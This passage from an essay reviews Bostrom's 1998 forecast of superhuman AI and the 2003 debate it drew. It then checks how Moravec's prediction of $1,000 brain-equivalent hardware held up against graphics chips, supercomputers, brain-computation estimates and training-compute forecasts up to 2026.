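All these dates are for the best experimental supercomputers. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years before researchers working on general AI had machines as fast. With that delay, the slowest case ends in 2034. Bostrom wrote in his abstract that there is a case for expecting superhuman AI within the "first third of the next century", and 2034 is just outside that period.

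Bostrom's assumptions lead to roughly Moravec's date if the computer must cost only $1,000, as in Moravec's forecast. Bostrom mentions a machine of 3 × 10^12 ops that the US government had ordered for $94 million. At that price, $1,000 buys about 32 million ops. Getting from there to 10^14 ops takes 21.6 doublings, which would end in 2019 if each takes 12 months and in 2030 if each takes 18.

Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012, and every date in his table for the upper figure falls after that. For later years he considered what was physically possible. Manufacturers could print finer circuits with extreme ultraviolet light or electron beams, stack circuits in layers, or switch to materials such as gallium arsenide. They could also connect many moderately fast processors, which suits a simulation of the brain because neurons work in parallel. He conceded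 that he could infer from these possibilities only what people could build if they wanted to, not when they would build it.

### Learning the way a brain does

Bostrom proposed that engineers find out how the brain learns, build a network that learns in the same way, and educate it like a child. This requires fast hardware, the right learning rules, a suitable initial structure and plenty of sensory input. He thought cameras, microphones and robot limbs could already supply the input. He did not expect anyone to program a mind line by line, and he had little hope for CYC, a huge store of facts and rules that a team had been entering by hand for over a decade.

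Engineers at the time usually trained artificial neural networks by backpropagation. This method compares a network's output with the correct answer, then works backwards through the network, adjusting each connection to reduce the error. Bostrom accepted that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but training times rose sharply as networks grew. Backpropagation also required a precise error for every output neuron, which everyday experience seldom provides, and brains did not appear to learn that way.

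Bostrom was more hopeful about Hebbian learning, which adjusts a connection according to the activity of the two neurons it joins and doesn't need to be given correct answers. In the early version, he called it "perfectly scaleable". In the revised version, he claimed only that it might scale better than backpropagation, and added that the brain must also learn from rewards and perhaps in ways not yet discovered. His doubts about backpropagation proved wrong, since developers now use it to train networks far larger than those he had in mind.

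The initial structure worried Bostrom more. If each mental ability depended on its own intricate inborn circuit, researchers would have to decipher them all. His main evidence against this was the plasticity of the cortex, its capacity to take on new functions. When experimenters rerouted visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks much the same across regions and even across species. Finally, he argued that human intelligence evolved too quickly for the cortex to have gained much detailed inborn content.

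Whales and dolphins are a difficulty because they have larger cortices than humans but no comparable language. Bostrom replied that the difference might be simple, such as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. He also acknowledged that older parts of the brain are less adaptable. People who lose the hippocampus can no longer learn new facts, and no other region takes over.

This evidence supports his view that much of the cortex shares a general way of learning, but it doesn't show how soon neuroscientists would discover how that learning works. Bostrom offered "a wild guess" that the discovery would take fifteen years, until 2012. He reasoned that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier and that its instruments were improving fast. He also accepted Moravec's explanation that slow computers had held AI back, and inferred that the cause of past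 failure would soon be gone. That inference holds only if slow hardware was the only serious obstacle, which Hanson had questioned.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the most capable people at almost everything, including scientific discovery, wisdom and social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with them.

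Bostrom expected superintelligence soon after human-level AI, because AIs would help to build better AIs and investors would have far more reason to pay for improvements. An AI could also copy another's skills without repeating the training. Even if the software never improved, a processor twice as fast would let the same program think twice as fast. A few more doublings would produce "weak superintelligence", with roughly human abilities at a much higher speed.

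Only this last step follows from the hardware trend, and it would not produce superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Running faster would let a mind of ordinary ability get much more done, but would not by itself make it wiser or more creative than the best humans. The stronger conclusion depends on AIs finding better software, and Bostrom had no trend from which to predict that.

Bostrom was confident that people would want to keep developing AI because every improvement would bring profits or military advantages, and he saw no natural place to stop before human level. He expected political opposition beyond that level, because superintelligence might threaten human survival, but he thought development would probably continue even if nobody could guarantee safety.

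### Bostrom's own review, 1998 to 2008

Bostrom added four postscripts to the paper. In October 1998 he reported that the US Department of Energy had ordered a 10^13-ops machine for 2000 at a cost of $85 million, which matched or slightly beat his trend. In August 2000 he wrote that hardware was moving "somewhat faster than expected", because IBM planned for its Blue Gene computer to run at over 10^15 ops by about 2005. He now thought the important measure was how much computing a fixed sum would buy, such as $100 million, which is a hundred thousand times Moravec's budget.

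By October 2005 the record holder, Blue Gene/L, had reached 2.6 × 10^14 ops. This was about a quarter of the speed Bostrom had anticipated in 2000, but it was well over Moravec's estimate for the brain and came within the period Bostrom had forecast in 1997. Speeds had doubled about every 12.7 months since then, close to his faster assumption. He also reported an independent estimate of about 10^14 ops for the whole brain, based on a reconstruction of early auditory processing. He saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

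The same postscript contains a much higher figure, based on the Blue Brain project, which IBM and the Swiss university EPFL had launched that May. The project aimed to simulate a cortical column of 10,000 neurons in real time at 22.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain in such detail would take about 2 × 10^19 ops, a hundred times his upper figure. His own count of 10^11 neurons would give 2.3 × 10^20, so he may have included only the cortex. If a model this detailed worked, it would prove that this much computing is enough, but a brain-equivalent program might need far less.

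In March 2008 Bostrom put the probability of superhuman AI by 2033 below 50%, and explained that in outlining "the case for" it he had not meant to deny that there was a case against. This fits the paper's cautious conclusion, where he calls the hardware likely but says only that it is "not implausible" to expect the necessary neuroscience within 15 years. People who read only the abstract could easily have thought he was more confident.

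### The 2003 symposium

Nobody seems to have published a commentary on Bostrom's 1998 paper itself, although Hanson, Sandberg and others commented on drafts. The public debate concerned a shorter successor, *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), which the journal Futures printed in 2003 with five commentaries. Bostrom wrote it in 1999 and allowed a longer period than in the 1998 paper, arguing that human-level AI might well appear within fifty years.

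Bostrom kept the hardware range of 10^14 to 10^17 ops but now assumed a doubling time of two years. He still expected supercomputers to reach the upper figure before 2019. That date follows only if the calculation starts from the 10^15 ops promised for Blue Gene in 2005. Starting from the speed IBM actually achieved that year gives 2023, although supercomputers had passed 10^17 ops by 2018. Bostrom added a second route to the software, in which tiny machines would take apart a frozen brain and record every neuron and synapse. A computer would run the map, so nobody would need to understand higher thought. He was more guarded about what would follow human-level AI, allowing that improvements might become harder to find.

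Bostrom answered the commentaries in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, quoting the passages he disputed. Jenkins had objected that Bostrom and AI developers treated intelligence as a matter of processing speed. Bostrom replied that he had used speed only to estimate the hardware needed to replicate human thought, and that intelligence would also depend on the software. He described his argument correctly, but it was uneven, because he could calculate dates for the hardware and offer only plausible routes to the software.

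Jenkins also accused Bostrom of confusing progress on AI's immediate goals with progress towards autonomous, hyper-intelligent beings. Bostrom answered that none of his arguments assumed that current researchers were trying to build such beings. That is true of the article under discussion, but the charge would have been stronger against his 1998 paper, where he quoted Moravec on machines that read text and recognise speech as signs that AI was progressing again.

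Bostrom and Jenkins disagreed most sharply over sensory input. Bostrom had called this part of the problem "trivial", given cameras, speakers and robotic arms. Jenkins called this Bostrom's "most astounding claim", because it seemed to equate processing signals with human experience, which culture, society and emotion all shape. Bostrom replied that people with severe sensory or motor disabilities can develop normal minds from far less information than a computer can receive. This is good evidence that limited input can be enough for a human brain. But those people also have human brains and grow up among others who teach them, so it does not answer the point about culture. Bostrom had said that his machine would need an education too, but he did not discuss how hard it would be to provide one.

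Bostrom had a better answer on emotion. A machine copied from the brain would include whatever part emotion plays in thinking, so he did not have to settle how large that part was. Jenkins also suggested that an ability to "just be" might separate humans from thinking machines. Bostrom replied that several gadgets in a box under his bed were just being, and doing nothing.

Jerry Ravetz, a philosopher of science, argued that anyone who knew how often computer systems malfunction would give up "fantasies" of machines "just getting smarter and smarter". Bostrom understood him to mean that bigger programs on faster computers contain so many more faults that the gains disappear. He thought this argument applied at best to classical AI, whose hand-written programs tend to fail completely when something goes wrong. Brains work reliably even though their neurons are unreliable, and software modelled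 on them might tolerate errors in the same way.

That reply addresses failing parts better than faulty designs, since a network can survive the loss of many neurons and still have learned the wrong thing. But Ravetz needed to show that faults would cancel all the gains for fifty years, under every approach, and the passages Bostrom quotes give no reason to expect that. Bostrom conceded that software looked harder than hardware or sensory input.

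The sociologist Steve Fuller accepted that such machines might come but doubted that they would matter much unless ordinary middle-class people across the world could use them. Bostrom replied that a finished AI program costs almost nothing to copy, and that even a few AIs could have large effects through their inventions. The copies would still need computers, however. If the first human-level AI required a $100 million machine, a $1,000 version would be 16.6 doublings away, or 25 years at 18 months per doubling. To get around this, Bostrom supposed that the first AIs might design molecular assemblers, machines that build products, including more computers, atom by atom. Fuller's doubt thus raises Moravec's condition of a cheap machine again, and Bostrom could dismiss it only by relying on a second technology that did not exist.

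Fuller also questioned whether solving familiar problems faster would impress anyone, since human rules of thumb tend to fail on problems that are really new. Bostrom answered that a machine modelled on the brain would handle new problems at least as well as people, because it could use all their methods and any others it discovered.

Graham Molitor accepted the main claims but pointed out that faster supercomputers already existed. Bostrom attributed the discrepancy to the article's age. Rakesh Kapoor did not dispute the forecast either, but he thought AI undesirable, called it "value-less and soul-less", and asked whether it would help the 1.2 billion people living on less than a dollar a day. Bostrom shared his concern about inequality and agreed that the risks were considerable, but thought it unreasonable to demand that one technology end poverty, war and climate change to count as worthwhile.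 He left open whether machine intelligence would raise or lower the total risk to humanity, and doubted that slowing its development would necessarily make it safer.

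## How the forecast of brain-equivalent hardware in the 2020s has held up

Moravec predicted that $1,000 would buy 10^14 operations a second in the 2020s. This happened in about 2022, and certainly by 2025, though the date depends on which operations one counts. But the chips that reached this speed were graphics chips, not the general-purpose processors whose progress he had plotted.

### When $1,000 bought 10^14 operations a second

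$1,000 in 1998 had the buying power of $1,796 in 2022 and $1,975 in 2025, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913-*. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a standard measure of computing prices, divides a graphics chip's theoretical peak speed for arithmetic on 32-bit numbers by its purchase price, leaving out electricity and cooling. Steven Ponce's chart of this series shows the best card of 2022, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, at over 50 billion FLOP/s per 2024 dollar. At that rate, $1,000 in 1998 dollars bought at least 9.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, almost exactly Moravec's figure.

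Launch prices and peak speeds for other hardware give a similar date. The last column shows the cost of 10^14 FLOP/s at 32-bit precision, in 1998 money.

| Date | Hardware | Price covers | Cost of 10^14 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | PC with a Radeon R9 295X2 | whole computer | $5,400 |
| October 2017 | PC with three Radeon RX Vega 64 cards | whole computer | $3,600 |
| November 2020 | PC with three GeForce RTX 3080 cards | whole computer | $2,000 |
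| September 2022 | GeForce RTX 4090 | card only | $1,080 |
| January 2025 | GeForce RTX 5090 | card only | $970 |
| March 2025 | Radeon RX 9070 XT | card only | $620 |

The RTX 5090 reaches Moravec's speed on a single card. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090* lists it at 104.8 trillion operations a second and $1,999, or $1,012 in 1998 money. Two of the cheaper Radeons cost $1,198 in 2025 and together performed 97 trillion operations a second, which left $777 for a processor, memory and a case.

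Prices have since gone back up because demand from AI companies has made memory expensive. Tom's Hardware's *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (2026) lists the RTX 5090 at $4,288 and the Radeon at $719. At the Radeon's new price, 10^14 FLOP/s still costs only about $750 in 1998 dollars.

Moravec, however, counted instructions rather than floating-point operations. Many instructions do no arithmetic, and one instruction on a graphics chip can do the same calculation on many numbers at once. When Katja Grace (2015) checked Moravec's forecast, she used a formula that converts his 100 million MIPS to only about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Hardware that fast cost about $1,000 in 1998 dollars by the end of 2017.

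A chip's speed also depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. AI programs mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which chips process faster. The $700 RTX 3080 of 2020 could perform about 119 trillion 16-bit operations a second, four times its 32-bit speed. Comparisons over time should therefore use one format. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that mixing formats nearly doubles the apparent progress of Nvidia's chips.

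### How graphics chips rescued the date

In 2009 Moravec was losing confidence in the forecast. According to Grace, he wrote that home computers had reached only about 10,000 MIPS and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. The same year J. Storrs Hall, who had written a book on the future of AI, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in the Foresight Institute's *HEPP*. Hall had expected a $1,000 machine to reach the scale Moravec described around 2020, but graphics cards now offered a couple of trillion operations a second for about $500. He took the midpoint of Moravec's estimates, 10^13.5 operations a second, as the requirement. Sixteen of these cards would have met it for $8,000, which a keen hobbyist could afford.

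Moravec and Hall disagreed because Moravec was looking at ordinary processors and Hall at graphics cards. In 2008 the best card already delivered about 10^12 FLOP/s for $1,000 of 1998 money, roughly a hundred times the speed of Moravec's home computer. The speed available at that price then rose about a hundredfold by 2022, doubling every 25 months. That is much slower than the 12 to 18 months Moravec had counted on, so his date held only because the switch to graphics chips had already brought such a large gain. Clemmensen had expected this kind of gain from specialised chips, and Moravec had doubted that it would last. On ordinary processors the forecast would have failed, since reaching 10^14 operations a second with $200 desktop processors in late 2020 would have cost about $26,000 in 1998 money.

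Memory has lagged much further behind. Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, and the RTX 5090 has 32,000, about a three-thousandth as much. Carlsmith warns that speed is often not the main constraint in brain modelling. He mentions a simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, who had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step because storing its synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes. If matching the brain requires as much memory as Moravec estimated, the $1,000 brain-equivalent computer does not exist yet.

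Bostrom's forecast for supercomputers also came true. His assumptions implied a date between 2015 and 2024, and in 2018 IBM's Summit became the first supercomputer to exceed 10^17 FLOP/s on the standard benchmark, at 1.22 × 10^17, according to TOP500's *June 2018* (2018). China's Sunway TaihuLight had a theoretical peak above 10^17 in 2016 but measured only 9.3 × 10^16. By 2020, Japan's Fugaku had exceeded Bostrom's unrounded upper figure of 2.5 × 10^17, running at about 4 × 10^17.

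Part of that progress came from bigger budgets. Developing and building Fugaku cost about $1 billion, or $630 million in 1998 dollars. That is nearly seven times the price of the $94 million machine that Bostrom mentioned.

### How much computing a brain needs

Moravec also raised his target over time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that he first compared switching operations in brains and computers, and arrived at 10^12 operations a second. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that speed in about ten years by wiring together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. He raised the figure to 10^13 in the mid-1980s, when he based his estimate on the retina and scaled it up to the brain by neuron count. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the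 figure rose to 10^14.

Each time Moravec revised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain, he raised it tenfold, but his forecast date hardly changed because computing had become cheaper faster than he had assumed. In the 1980s he expected a $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s he expected a $1,000 machine by about 2030. Hardware that met his 1980s estimate was on sale for $1,000 at the end of 2013.

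Later work has widened the uncertainty around the retina estimate. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) objects that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. It can anticipate movement, signal when something expected fails to appear, and adapt to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells suggest that the retina alone needs 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's 10^9.

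Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain adds more uncertainty, because the brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times the retina's size, depending on whether the comparison uses mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's retina figure then gives 10^12 to 10^15 operations a second for the brain, and the neural networks give 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats the higher range as weak evidence, because a network may do much more arithmetic than its task requires.

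The same approach works for vision in the cortex. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories needs about 10^9 operations per image, or 10^10 a second at a human pace of ten images. Carlsmith's middle case has three steps:

- Such sorting uses 1% of the visual cortex, which is 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain.
- Doing it as well as a person would take 100 times more computing, or 10^12 FLOP/s.
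- Dividing by the brain's share gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith calls the 1% and the factor of 100 "very made-up", and they determine the answer.

Carlsmith relies more on counting signals at synapses. About 10^13 to 10^15 spikes cross synapses each second. He allows 1 to 100 operations for each, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain's abilities, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Moravec's figure is within the plausible range but is a tenth of Carlsmith's central guess.

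Some estimates are far higher. In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers put the brain at 10^21 FLOP/s or more and concluded that a technological singularity, a runaway acceleration of progress, was unlikely this century. He multiplied the number of neurons by the number of synapses on each neuron, the number of branches that receive their signals, 200 time steps a second, and several steps of recent history for both synapses and branches.

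Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, objected in 2021 that Dettmers's estimate counts every pairing of a synapse with a branch, although most synapses are not on any given branch. A simulation could work out each synapse's effect and then combine the effects branch by branch, so the numbers of operations would be added rather than multiplied. It could also keep a running summary of the neuron's state instead of revisiting past steps. Byrnes's corrections lowered the total about 50,000-fold, though he warned against treating the result as his own estimate. Dettmers's conclusion also requires that no program could do the brain's work with less computation.

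In 2008 Bostrom and Sandberg published much higher figures for a different purpose. They estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain, which means copying its working parts in software. Grace reports that they gave 10^18, 10^22 or 10^25 FLOP/s, depending on how much biological detail the copy must include.

If graphics cards keep improving at their 2008–2022 pace, $1,000 will buy 10^15 FLOP/s around the end of 2029, 10^17 in 2043 and 10^21 in 2071. Moravec's price forecast held up for the computing power he thought would match the human brain, but nobody yet knows whether that estimate is right.

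The acceptable price is just as debatable. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) based it on a person's wages. At $100 an hour for three years, a machine that replaces a person is worth $2.6 million. Using that price and a brain of 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s, AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that affordable brain-level hardware already existed. On its assumptions, hardware becomes competitive at somewhere between 4 billion and 130 billion FLOP/s per dollar. The best cards entered that range some years ago but have not passed the top of it.

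### From a brain's speed to the cost of training

Even perfect neuroscience might not produce a single correct figure, because "equivalent to the brain" can mean several things. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. One can ask how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that carries the same traffic, or the fewest that could, but the steel bridge has no brick count of its own. Likewise, copying each neuron's behaviour takes a different amount of computing from doing a person's job. The least that could do the job may be much lower than either amount, but Carlsmith asks only how much would be enough.

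Moravec's forecast left out the computing needed to train modern AI. A program that learns must run many times during training, so training it can take far more computing than using it for one task afterwards. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that used 10^10 operations to classify a picture and 10^19, a billion times more, to learn how. Training uses computing and data to produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand, but a machine that only matches the brain's speed can't supply enough computing for it in a reasonable time.

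In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built a forecast on this difference. Cotra used the brain's speed to help estimate how much compute it would take to train a human-level AI. One version of the estimate assumed that the AI had to learn tasks lasting seconds, and others assumed much longer tasks, which take more training. Another was based on the computation performed by all animal brains during evolution. Cotra weighted the results and estimated when developers could afford that much compute, given trends in spending, chip prices and the efficiency of training methods. The median date was in the early 2050s.

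In 2021 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the approach in an imaginary dialogue that uses Moravec as a cautionary example. The fictional Moravec predicts in 1988 that human-level AI will arrive around 2010, when supercomputers reach 10^13 operations a second. Yudkowsky replies that the date depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing an AI needs at each level of knowledge. He argues that only the first has a trend to extrapolate, and that not knowing either of the others is enough to ruin the prediction.

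Readers objected that the real Moravec had not said this. In his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, he expected $10 million supercomputers to reach the necessary speed before 2010 and $1,000 home machines to reach it by 2030. He also predicted that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years. The readers were right, since 2010 was his date for an expensive computer, not for AI. The hardware forecast came true early. *Robot Predictions Evolution* records that in 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and exceeded 10^13 operations a second. But Yudkowsky's general argument doesn't depend on the misreading, because Moravec had no way to calculate when the software would follow.

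By 2026 Cotra's forecast looked about twenty years too late. Scott Alexander reviewed it that February in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found that Cotra had predicted spending and chip prices well but had badly underestimated improvements in training methods. Cotra had expected these to make a given amount of computing about 30% more effective each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Together with longer training runs and other differences, this made effective computing grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Putting the newer figures into a later version of the model moved its date to 2030. Using only the most plausible brain-based estimate hardly changed the result.

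A critic replied to Alexander that averaging several estimates helps only if each has some connection to the facts, and that the estimate of computation in prehistoric worms, which dominated the evolutionary figure, had none. The critic also considered the recent practice of letting models compute for longer before they answer to be the kind of change Yudkowsky had expected. Alexander had thought that change too small to explain the error.

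Alexander's recalculation makes a good case that the method could have worked with better inputs. It also supports Yudkowsky's warning, because the input that made the forecast wrong was the rate of algorithmic progress, on which Cotra had admitted spending the least time. Moravec's forecast had no term for algorithmic progress. When training methods become three times as efficient each year, the computing needed to reach a given ability falls tenfold in about two years, so a tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power matters much less than it did in Moravec's calculation.

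### AI in 2026 and the wait for cheap machines

According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems at the start of 2026 could do most tasks that take people seconds, were progressing through those that take hours, and had almost reached those that take a full day. By December, the leading systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their training ran on thousands of specialised chips in data centres.

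According to the research group Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations a second, a measure that multiplies the number of operations by the length in bits of the numbers involved. For 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 1.7 × 10^14 operations a second for $1,000 of 1998 money, so these companies were also paying about the price Moravec had forecast. Epoch's figures add up to about $196 billion of chips in 2025, with a combined speed equal to that of well over 100 million human brains by Moravec's estimate.

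Training explains much of the difference. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train, which would have taken a machine with Moravec's 10^14 operations a second 32 years. GPT-5, released in 2025 and already superseded, took 5 × 10^25 operations by one estimate, or 16,000 years on the same machine. To train GPT-5 in 100 days, a developer would need $66 million worth of chips at late-2025 prices if the chips ran constantly at peak speed. They don't in practice, so the developer would need more of them, and would also have to pay for buildings, electricity, staff and failed experiments.

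Moravec ruled out such spending because he was imagining a machine that did one person's work, but a developer can train a model once and then run many copies. His $1,000 threshold was too low even for a single machine. Grace calculated that a $1,000 brain working 40 hours a week for a few years would cost 16 cents an hour, and that a machine that could replace a $50-an-hour worker around the clock for three years would be worth about $1 million. At that price, the hardware becomes worth buying more than ten years before Moravec's date.

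Villa was therefore right that people would pay for large machines, but in 1998 the money would not have bought enough computing power. The $94 million supercomputer in Bostrom's paper, at 3 × 10^12 operations a second, would have taken about a thousand years to train GPT-3, even if its designers had known how to do it.
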